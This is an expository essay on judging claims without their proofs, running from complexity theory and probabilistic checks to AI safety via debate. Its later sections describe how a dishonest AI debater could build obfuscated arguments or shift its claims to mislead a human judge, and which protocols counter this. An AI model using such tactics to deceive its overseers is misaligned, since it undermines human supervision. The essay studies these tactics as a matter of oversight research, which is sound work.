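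Bellare and Goldwasser gave evidence that some other problems in NP behave differently. They assume that certificates make more problems solvable in *double exponential* time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially (EE ≠ NEE in their notation). Under this assumption, they construct a problem in NP where finding any kind of certificate is harder than deciding whether one exists. Someone who could instantly decide every case still could not find certificates in polynomial time. The assumption is plausible but unproved, and nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP.

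The problem they construct is artificial, but they suggest a natural candidate, which is recognising squares modulo N. A number x is a square modulo N if some whole number's square leaves remainder x when divided by N. For example, 15 is a square modulo 77 because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15, and 13 is a certificate for this. For large N, every known method of proving that x is a square relies on being able to factor N. Nobody knows whether someone who could recognise squares could also factor N. It may be possible to judge every claim that x is a square modulo N without being able to find the roots.

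Earlier work had shown something similar for particular kinds of certificate. Under a different assumption, Leslie Valiant described a problem where the answer is always yes, so judging takes no work, yet no polynomial-time method finds the certificates. Judging could still be as hard as proving in this example, because anyone who knows that the answer is always yes presumably knows a general argument for it, and that argument proves each claim without producing a certificate of the kind Valiant specified. Bellare and Goldwasser's result is stronger because it applies to every kind of certificate that could define the problem.

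Alan Selman found that the symbol-by-symbol method can also fail. If P ≠ NP, there are problems where a questioner can't use correct answers about whole questions to work out, in polynomial time, which beginnings of a certificate can be completed. A questioner with such a critic would get a yes to the first question but be unable to determine the first symbol in polynomial time.

A critic may therefore be able to judge restricted families of claims correctly with less work than the author. But in general, deciding whether a gap in a proof can be filled by an argument of a given length is still as hard as finding that argument.

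### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most of these conclusions depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Fortnow believes it but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. In November 2026 Anthropic published a claimed proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper as saying that it does not resolve P versus NP. Lean has checked the argument, but Anthropic stated in its documentation that no human mathematician had.

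Even if P ≠ NP were proved, we could conclude little about any particular critic. The classes describe how algorithms perform in the worst case as questions grow, and the questions people actually ask may be easier. Programs called SAT solvers routinely determine whether formulas from chip design and software testing are satisfiable, even when the formulas have very many variables. Fortnow points out in the same Computational Complexity post that P could differ from NP while such programs and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. P could also equal NP, but with an algorithm too slow to use.

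The gaps in an ordinary paper are probably among the easier cases, because the author usually had an argument in mind and expected readers to be able to find it. A critic who has read widely in the field will recognise many of the missing arguments, and the worst-case difficulty is irrelevant for those.

A writer who wants to mislead a critic can choose claims that are harder to check. Suppose the writer multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes only the product, N. The writer then picks a number M and asserts, without proof, that the smaller prime factor of N is below M. The writer knows whether this is true. A critic who could judge such assertions correctly for every M could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie. This would take about 1,000 judgments, because a 300-digit number has about 1,000 binary digits.

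Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the belief that nobody can factor numbers like N in a reasonable time. If that belief is right, the critic cannot practically judge all of these assertions, even though they concern only one number and its two factors. The writer could settle any of them by revealing the factors, which the critic could check with one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

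## Ways to judge a claim without finding its proof

For some families of claims, a critic can be almost certain that a claim is true without having any idea how to prove it. These cases are counterexamples to the premise that having good enough grounds to judge a claim amounts to having a proof. The critic runs a random test in some cases and questions someone who knows more in others.

### Testing an identity at random points

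Suppose a writer claims, without argument, that for all numbers a, b, c and d

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A critic could multiply out both sides, but it is quicker to pick random numbers, say a = 3, b = 7, c = 2 and d = 5, and find that both sides equal 1,682. If the writer had written a plus sign instead of the minus, the right side would have equaled 2,522, and the critic could have rejected the claim.

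One match could be a coincidence, but for polynomials the chance of that is limited. A polynomial is an expression built from variables and constants by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Moving everything to one side turns the claim into the statement that some polynomial is always zero. Its *degree*, d, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so here d is 4. Suppose the critic picks a value for each variable independently and at random from a set S of |S| numbers. If the polynomial is not always zero, the chance that it comes out as zero is at most d/|S|. This is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

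With one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With two variables, x and y, let i be the highest power of x that appears. The coefficient of that power is a polynomial in y of degree at most d − i, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If it isn't zero, substituting y leaves a polynomial of degree i in x alone, and a random x is a root with probability at most i/|S|. These two bounds add up to d/|S|. Repeating the argument proves the lemma for any number of variables.

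If an identity has degree 10 and each trial draws from a million possible values, a false claim passes one trial with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000, and three independent trials with probability at most one in 10¹⁵.

A critic who wants certainty may have to do far more work. With one variable, checking 11 different values proves an identity of degree 10, because a nonzero polynomial of degree 10 has at most 10 roots. With 30 variables, the same method needs a grid of 11³⁰ points, or about 1.7 × 10³¹. Multiplying out can also be impractical, since a product of 50 brackets with two terms each expands to about 10¹⁵ terms.

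Nobody knows an efficient method that avoids random choices and works for every identity. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best methods known without random choices take exponential time in general. It also gives a method for polynomials of a fixed degree d in t variables, with arithmetic in a fixed finite number system, such as remainders modulo a prime. The running time is proportional to the length of the calculation times tᵈ⁻¹. For degree 10 and 100 variables, tᵈ⁻¹ is 10¹⁸. Improving the exponent even slightly would settle one of two long-standing open problems about how large some computations must be.

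A false identity has a short certificate, a point where the two sides differ. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every true identity. Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that finding one would also prove lower bounds of a kind complexity theorists have long sought. A critic who asks the author to justify a complicated identity might therefore be asking for a proof that neither of them could write, even though the critic could judge the claim in seconds.

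This exception may not last. Many theorists expect that a fast method without random choices exists, and a record of running it would serve as a short proof. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024), a survey of the field, lists whether such a method exists among the major open questions in complexity theory.

The critic must also choose the points after the writer has fixed the claim, and in a way the writer can't predict. A writer who knew that the critic always tried the whole numbers from 1 to 10 could add the term (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10) to one side of a true identity. The resulting equation would be false but would pass all ten tests.

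### Checking a claimed matrix product

In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar test for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry in the product AB comes from multiplying a row of A by a column of B, term by term, and adding the results. For two n-by-n matrices, the textbook method takes n³ multiplications.

Suppose a writer claims that AB = C. The critic picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cr. If the claim is true, the two always match. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the writer's C has 51 in place of 50.

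| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Half of the choices expose the error here, and at least half will expose an error in any false claim. If the entry in row i and column j is wrong, changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in row i, so that difference can't be zero both times.

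A false claim passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook method. No known way of multiplying matrices takes only about n² steps, though some are faster than the textbook method.

Freivalds's test is a weaker exception than the test for identities. The critic already knows how to prove the claim by recomputing the product, so the test only saves labour.

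### Questioning a prover

In an *interactive proof*, a critic asks unpredictable questions of a *prover* the critic does not trust. The prover may have much more computing power than the critic. Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a critic check a sum with far too many terms to add up.

The formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), from the discussion of certificates, gives a small example. Suppose the prover claims that exactly two of its eight assignments satisfy it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the polynomial

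g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz)

This equals 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding its eight values counts the satisfying assignments. The protocol deals with one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up g over the four choices of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, 1 + x − x². The critic checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 1 = 2.
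2. The critic picks a random x, say 5, where that polynomial equals −19. The prover now fixes x = 5, leaves y open and sends −15 + 7y + 4y². Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −4, which add up to −19.
3. The critic picks y = 3, where the new polynomial equals 42. The prover sends 28 − 119z + 105z², and its values at 0 and 1 are 28 and 14, which add up to 42.
4. The critic picks z = 2, where the last polynomial equals 210, and computes g(5, 3, 2) without help. It is also 210, so the critic accepts.

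Now suppose the prover claims that there are three satisfying assignments. The correct first polynomial would expose the false claim, because its values add up to 2, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two values of x. If the critic picks x at random from a million values, the false polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong total for the next round, and the prover has to defend another false claim about a smaller sum. The chance that a false polynomial gives the correct value in any of the three rounds is at most six in a million. If that never happens, the prover ends up making a false claim about a single value of g, which the critic detects by computing that value.

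A formula with 40 variables has over a trillion assignments, but the protocol takes only 40 rounds. The prover still has to sum over all the assignments. Both sides work with remainders modulo a large prime to keep the numbers short.

The prover could use the same protocol to show that no assignment satisfies a formula, by claiming that the total is zero. No known type of short certificate always proves this, so a conversation can establish claims that may have no short written proof. The prover convinces the critic by answering questions that nobody could have predicted. Debate between AI systems resembles an interactive proof with two provers who argue opposite sides.

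A prover can even convince a critic without revealing the proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these *zero-knowledge proofs* in 1985. Suppose a prover claims that 15 is a square modulo 77, as in the earlier example, and wants to keep the root, 13, secret. (A real example would use a number far too large to factor.)

1. The prover picks a random number t, say 10, and sends the remainder of t², which is 23.
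2. The critic tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals t, and the critic checks that 10² leaves remainder 23. On tails, the prover reveals the remainder of 13t, which is 53. The critic checks that 53² leaves the same remainder as 15 × 23, which is 37.

If 15 were not a square modulo 77, no prover could answer correctly for both results of the toss, because dividing one answer by the other would give a square root of 15. (This ignores the rare numbers that share a factor with 77.) So a false claim has at most a one in two chance of passing each round, and at most about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

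The critic never sees both answers for the same t, and either answer alone is a random number. The critic could have made up a similar exchange without the prover by choosing the result of the coin toss first and working backwards, so the exchange doesn't help the critic find 13.

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson later showed that, if secure encryption is possible, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. This includes the problem of whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. An author who had a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture could in principle convince a referee that it exists without showing any of it, but somebody would first have had to find the proof.

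### When a claim has passed every test so far

A critic who has neither a prover nor a random test with a known error rate may still have many examples. *GoldbachGPU* (2026) reports that Goldbach's conjecture had been checked up to 10⁴ in the nineteenth century and has since been checked up to 4 × 10¹⁸. *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still gives the latter figure as the record.

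Another claim about primes, that a standard estimate of how many there are is never too low, passed every direct test but is false. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be the estimate, which is the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, the estimate is never too low up to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Mathematicians have since proved that this happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, though nobody has identified a specific x where π(x) is larger.

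Theory explains why computing was a poor guide here. The estimate is usually too high by a certain margin, and the error fluctuates around that margin. Littlewood showed that the largest fluctuations, relative to the margin, grow at least as fast as log log log x. That quantity is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only about 1.9 at 10³¹⁶, so extending the checks from a million to 10¹⁹ barely tested the claim.

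For Goldbach's conjecture, theory suggests that the claim is true. A rough estimate, which treats primes as if they were scattered at random, gives more than a quadrillion ways to write an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ as a sum of two primes, and the estimate grows with the number. A counterexample would have no such ways, so it would have to fall enormously short of the estimate. This is better evidence than the number of successful cases, but it is not a proof, because primes are not random.

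*An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026) claims to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Its abstract bases the result on a proof that the number of pairs of primes adding up to 2n is O(n/ln² n). In standard notation this is only an upper bound, which would hold even if some even numbers had no such pairs. A critic can reject that step as stated without knowing whether the conjecture is true, although the full argument might contain the lower bound it needs.

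A few examples can settle a claim. One of Weber's mathematicians used the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8 to judge a claim about remainders on division by 4. The remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n, and those four numbers cover all four possible remainders. Anyone who notices this can turn his examples into a proof.

### Why mathematicians do not accept a random test as a proof

Fallis, who classified the gaps in proofs, also argued that mathematicians have no good reason to reject probabilistic arguments, since they accept long proofs that are more likely to be wrong. Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) defends the mathematicians. Its main example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number n is prime using randomly chosen smaller numbers. If n is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices will show this, so n passes k random trials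 with probability at most 1/4ᵏ. With twenty trials, this is less than one in a trillion. By comparison, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry) is about 10,000 pages long and almost certainly contains invalid steps.

Easwaran concedes that such a test can make an author more certain than a long proof can. But the test isn't transferable, because the text alone can't convince an expert who doesn't trust the author. If an author publishes 100 numbers that failed to expose n as composite, they are good evidence that n is prime only if the author chose them at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n can fail to expose it, so a dishonest author could often find 100 of them. Agreeing on a fixed list in advance wouldn't always help, because the author might be free to choose a composite n that no number on the list exposes.

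The same is true of an interactive proof. A recording of the conversation about 15 and 77 would not convince anyone else, because the prover and the critic could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test themselves. An author might write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime, as anyone can confirm with enough rounds of Miller–Rabin. Readers then don't need to trust the author's random numbers. Mathematicians already let readers supply their own reasoning. For example, a paper can say that 3/10 is less than 4/13 and leave readers to check it by cross-multiplying or comparing decimals.

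Easwaran had anticipated this reply. He says that a reader who repeats the test goes through different steps from the author's, so the two do not share one proof. The reader gains evidence, as a scientist does by repeating an experiment. Jackson seems right that the reader need not trust anyone, and a critic who only wants a verdict needs nothing more. However, unlike someone convinced by a proof, who can pass on its steps, someone convinced by a random test can only tell the next person to run it again.

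Transferability may also be too strict a standard for proofs that mathematicians accept. D'Alessandro points to Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, which contained incorrect statements and incomplete arguments that other experts had to repair. Mathematicians still credit him with the proof. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis agrees that the community's goals matter, but argues that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely.

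Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case because a reader can check any part of one but may have to rely on a machine for the whole. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has about 17 million lines, and that specialists confirmed that it passes several independent checkers and that its final statement matches the original problem. Anyone can repeat those checks without trusting Alpöge, but the checks alone don't provide an understanding of the proof. The mathematician Brian Conrad, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, objected to that lack of understanding, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

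### What a cheap test requires

A random test can support accepting a claim when a false claim would fail in a known share of cases. A false polynomial identity of low degree fails at almost every point, and a wrong matrix product fails for at least half of the choices of the random vector r. But a single even number could make Goldbach's conjecture false, and Easwaran notes that nobody has an upper limit on how often a number would pass if the conjecture were false.

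Rejecting a claim needs no such limit. Claim A, that n² + n + 41 is always prime, holds for the first forty values but fails for about three quarters of those below a million. A critic who tested ten random values from that range would find no failures less than once in 500,000 attempts. Random testing is therefore better here than starting from the smallest numbers, but a critic who found no failures would still need some theory to judge how strongly that result supported the claim.

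A random test of a step is better evidence than the fact that most steps like it are sound, because the test's result depends on whether that particular step is true. Weber's mathematicians eventually accepted 88% of the assertions they judged, so a critic who approved everything unread would have agreed with them most of the time. But that critic would be equally confident about the sound assertions and the faulty ones. Easwaran illustrates the problem with a lottery ticket, whose owner can be almost certain that it will lose but would be just as certain if it were the winning ticket.

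By the *PCP theorem* of 1992, a writer can re-encode any complete formal proof so that a critic can check it by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. This works because the encoding makes even a single error show up almost everywhere. If the claim has no proof within the length limit, the critic rejects the text at least half the time, whatever the writer puts in it. But the writer needs a complete proof to encode, so an argument that replaces missing steps with "clearly" can't be checked this way until those steps are filled in.

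Unjustified steps in informal arguments seldom meet these conditions. "The other case is similar" is too vague for a critic to test at random points. "This bound extends to all such curves" may be precise, but perhaps nobody knows how to choose a random curve or how many curves would break the bound if it were false. Some unjustified steps do rest on an identity or a calculation, which a critic should test numerically before looking for a proof.

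A critic can question an author about a much wider range of steps than the sum-check protocol covers, but the protocol works because of two guarantees that ordinary conversation lacks. A false answer almost always forces the prover to make another false claim, and the critic can check the last claim alone. An author defending a step marked "clearly" can answer each question with another plausible assertion, and the critic may never reach one that is easy to check.

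## Debate: asking the claimant for the missing argument

An author who writes "clearly" can often give more of the argument when asked. *Debate* is a proposal for making AI systems do this under fixed rules. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check on their own.

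When the dispute is over an unjustified step, one system, the claimant, defends the step, and the other, the critic, challenges it. The claimant must then split the step into smaller claims that together imply it, so the critic doesn't have to reconstruct the missing argument. The critic disputes one of the smaller claims as false, the claimant splits that one, and they continue until the judge can check what remains.

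A critic reading a finished proof alone can't ask anyone for the argument that the word "clearly" skips. In a debate, the critic can demand that argument, and the claimant loses if they can't supply it. This puts the burden of proof on the side that should have the evidence. The prover in the sum-check protocol also has to answer questions, but there the verifier can use algebra to catch false answers. Debate is meant for claims in ordinary language, so it has to rely on an opponent who gains by exposing mistakes.

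Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The critic objects that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake, and the claimant replies that the lemma "follows trivially" from an earlier theorem and a definition. The claimant then has to justify this with smaller and smaller inferences until the judge can check one. The judge may not need to know all the terms. Someone who has never heard of a left adjoint can still see that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the free functor is unique. The critic can't prolong the debate by rejecting one statement after another, because it said at the start where the *first* mistake was. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example, and asked whether a debater could use a statement that looks logical but has a hidden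 flaw.

### Finding one false step among 1,024

Suppose the claimant asserts, with no argument, that there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024. The correct number is 172. A judge working alone might have to test all 1,024 numbers.

In a debate, the claimant must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If it gives the correct figure of 97 for the lower half, it has to give 76 for the upper half, which is one too many. The critic then chooses the upper half, and the claimant must split that half in the same way.

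| Round | Numbers in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 961 to 1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1,001 to 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1,001 to 1,002 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

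After ten rounds the claimant has to maintain that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143, and rules for the critic. The judge has had to check only ten additions and this one division. To defend a total that was too high, the claimant had to count some composite number as prime, though it need not have been 1,001. If the claimant had started with 172 and given correct figures throughout, the critic would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number, whichever half the critic chose in each round.

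The same halving works for an argument of 1,024 steps. The claimant states what the argument has established after step 512, the critic says which half is faulty, and after ten rounds only one step is in dispute. Doubling the length adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds. An argument of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, too long for anyone to write down, would take 1,000 rounds.

### What perfect debaters could settle

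Debates can be much shorter than the arguments they are about, so in theory they can settle very hard questions. *PSPACE* is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either. Irving and colleagues showed that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge gets the right answer from a debate of polynomial length if both sides play optimally.

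The proof builds up from NP. If only the claimant speaks, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there an x that passes my check?" If the critic may reply, the question becomes "Is there an x that passes my check whatever reply y the critic gives?" Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "whatever". By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with a polynomial number of exchanges and a quick check at the end. The claimant has a winning strategy when the answer is yes, and the critic has one when it is no. The judge only needs to run the final check to see who won, which doesn't require knowing how to find the winning moves.

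*Optimal play* means that each side always finds the best available move, however much computing that takes. If a critic claims that a gap in an argument can't be filled in 1,000 symbols or fewer, an author who plays optimally would fill it if that were possible, so the author's silence would prove the critic right. A real author might miss an answer that exists, so the critic learns very little from their silence.

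For another example, suppose the claimant asserts that Goldbach's conjecture holds up to 10¹⁰⁰, meaning that every even number from 4 to 10¹⁰⁰ is a sum of two primes. Each round, the claimant splits the range in half and the critic chooses which half to examine. After about 330 rounds one even number is left, and a short computer search finds two primes that add up to it. If the critic were perfect, the claimant's victory would settle the whole assertion, because the critic would have steered the debate to any counterexample. A real critic has no idea which half to choose, so the judge learns only that one very large even number is a sum of two primes.

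Irving and colleagues described optimal play as "unachievable for any practical system", but they hoped that debaters who came close to it would still be honest. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that people would have to test this for each kind of question.

### Faults that neither side can find

In the Goldbach example, the critic doesn't know whether there is a fault to find. Even a critic who is certain that there is one may not know where it is. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest claimant makes an argument with so many parts that neither side can efficiently find the faulty one, even though both know that the conclusion is false. The honest critic can only reply that each part has a small chance of being wrong.

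Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest claimant says that it has no prime factors (other than itself) and offers two supporting claims:

1. It has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

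The claimant chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. The critic knows that at least one is false. But a critic who could reliably pick a false one, round after round, could close in on a factor just as the earlier debate closed in on 1,001. In a debate, the critic doesn't have to find the claimant's missing proof, but choosing the right part to challenge is as hard as factoring the number.

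A critic who guesses is less likely to find the false part of a claim when the claim has more parts. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, and the smaller prime is below the square root of RSA-2048. Suppose the claimant divides the numbers up to that square root into 100 ranges and asserts of each one that it contains no prime factor. Exactly one assertion is false, and a critic who picks at random finds it 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the claimant defends a true assertion. Repeating the debate 69 times would give the critic an even chance of picking the false assertion at least once. But the claimant can split every range into 100 smaller ones, which reduces the critic's chance in each debate to one in 10,000.

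Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest side has a short argument, consisting of a primality test and a proof that the test works, and might persuade the judge that a mistake in this argument would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano worried more about arguments that look less strange, and gave a general method for constructing them.

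To defend a false statement F, the claimant picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts both A and "A implies F". (In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false.) One of these assertions must be false, but which one depends on whether A is true. The claimant defends each in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C.

| Assertion | When it is false |
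|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| (B implies A) implies A | A and B are both false |
| C implies (A implies F) | A and C are both true |
| (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four assertions is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C. Seven levels of splitting produce 128 assertions, only one of which is false, so a critic who guesses will find it less than 1% of the time.

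Such a claimant can't give a proper argument for the step, but it can always replace the step with smaller unjustified ones. By the time the judge checks one of these, that smaller step is probably true, so ordinary debate doesn't reveal that the argument is missing.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest claimant may need one too. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help, because all the steps in an honest argument are right and so are almost all the steps in an obfuscated one. A dishonest critic can also claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check a large share of the steps, which debate was meant to avoid. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many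 flaws to overturn them.

Barnes and Christiano reached this view after running debates between people about physics problems. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and also get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One honest argument already had around 30 parts when less than half of it was written. When the two sides disagreed about a final claim, they differed by at most about 100% against 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

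These debates are good evidence that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but they don't establish how often AI systems would do so. Barnes and Christiano also had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws.

Some other dishonest tactics turned out to be easier to stop. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is *cross-examination*, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later debate and so can't adjust its answers to suit the latest challenge. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues also suggests that it helps to make debaters commit to a claim in advance. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, and between them revealed six pixels to the judge. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when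 its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the opponent could change its answer. Cross-examination doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because the claimant can answer every question consistently.

### Making the claimant write out the whole argument

The simplest way to stop a claimant from producing new assertions forever is to demand the whole argument at the start. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. The claimant writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. The critic names one step, and the judge checks that step and the earlier steps it uses.

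An honest critic of a 1,024-step argument can check the steps in order until they reach a bad one, which is tedious but takes no insight into where the fault might be. For an argument of T steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor, a claimant would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ lines, so they can no longer bluff this way.

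Debate needs two competing systems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about questioning a single prover fail once a computation can consult a "black box", which gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is one such black box.

Both debaters must predict accurately how a person would judge any step, since actual people see only the disputed one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the ability of AI systems. The claimant must also already have the argument, because this kind of debate reduces the work of judging an argument but not the work of finding one. For a claim that needs a proof, their theorem counts the honest side's work only from the point where it has the proof. A claimant who knows the paragraph that proves claim B, about sums of two squares, can write it down and win, but has nothing to write for Goldbach's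 conjecture, which has no known proof.

Debate catches a step that the claimant can't justify, because the critic can point to the word "clearly" and the judge can see that no reason follows. The judge must still decide which omissions are harmless, as a referee does. Debate also rejects some true claims, because an expert may be right to trust a conclusion from long experience but be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could follow line by line.

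Human judges also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version in which the claimant predicts how they will split. Suppose the two systems are reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the claimant leaves out one study, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes this, several people look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. This works well only if small errors in the predictions have little effect on the conclusion. The more sensitive the conclusion is to these errors, the more human judgements the method needs, and for the most sensitive arguments it doesn't reduce the number needed at all.

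### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of the original debate, in which the two sides explored only a small part of a huge argument. In June 2025 a group that included all three designers of the doubly-efficient version proposed a debate that keeps the splitting but changes the critic's job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the current version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, where they call the claimant the *prover* and the critic the *estimator*.

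1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability of each combination of true and false answers to the smaller claims. It doesn't have to say which one is wrong.
3. The prover picks a smaller claim and says whether the estimator has rated it too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the estimator rates the new parts. If the new ratings don't fit the old one, the prover earns a reward, but only if it predicted the direction of the error.
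5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's ratings.

In the earlier example, an argument has 100 parts, arranged as ten groups of ten, and one hidden fault. The estimator says that exactly one group is faulty and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives each group a 90% chance of being sound and the conclusion no chance. The prover picks a group, and the estimator rates each of its ten parts at 99%. All ten are probably true, so the prover can complain only that the estimator rated a true statement at 99% instead of 100%, and the reward for such a small error is tiny. When neither side can find the fault, the estimator therefore wins, whereas the prover would have won in the original debate.

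However, a dishonest estimator could give the same ratings when all 100 parts are true. The honest prover could again point only to an error of one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument from an obfuscated one if the conclusion depends on every part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can split its claim in a *stable* way. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related.

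If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts, an error in one part chosen at random gives ε = 1/10 and always overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 10. If the conclusion needs only six of the ten, and all ten are true, five have to be wrong together to overturn it, so ρ is only 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

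Their main theorem gives a guarantee for each side, where d is the number of levels of splitting:

- An honest prover who can answer every smaller claim correctly, and whose splits are ρ-stable, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs somewhat more computing than the prover, and the second guarantee doesn't require stability.

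A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly therefore earns, on average, at most about 60% of the reward an honest prover could earn, so training should push it towards correct answers. The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, and the judge may still get an individual debate wrong.

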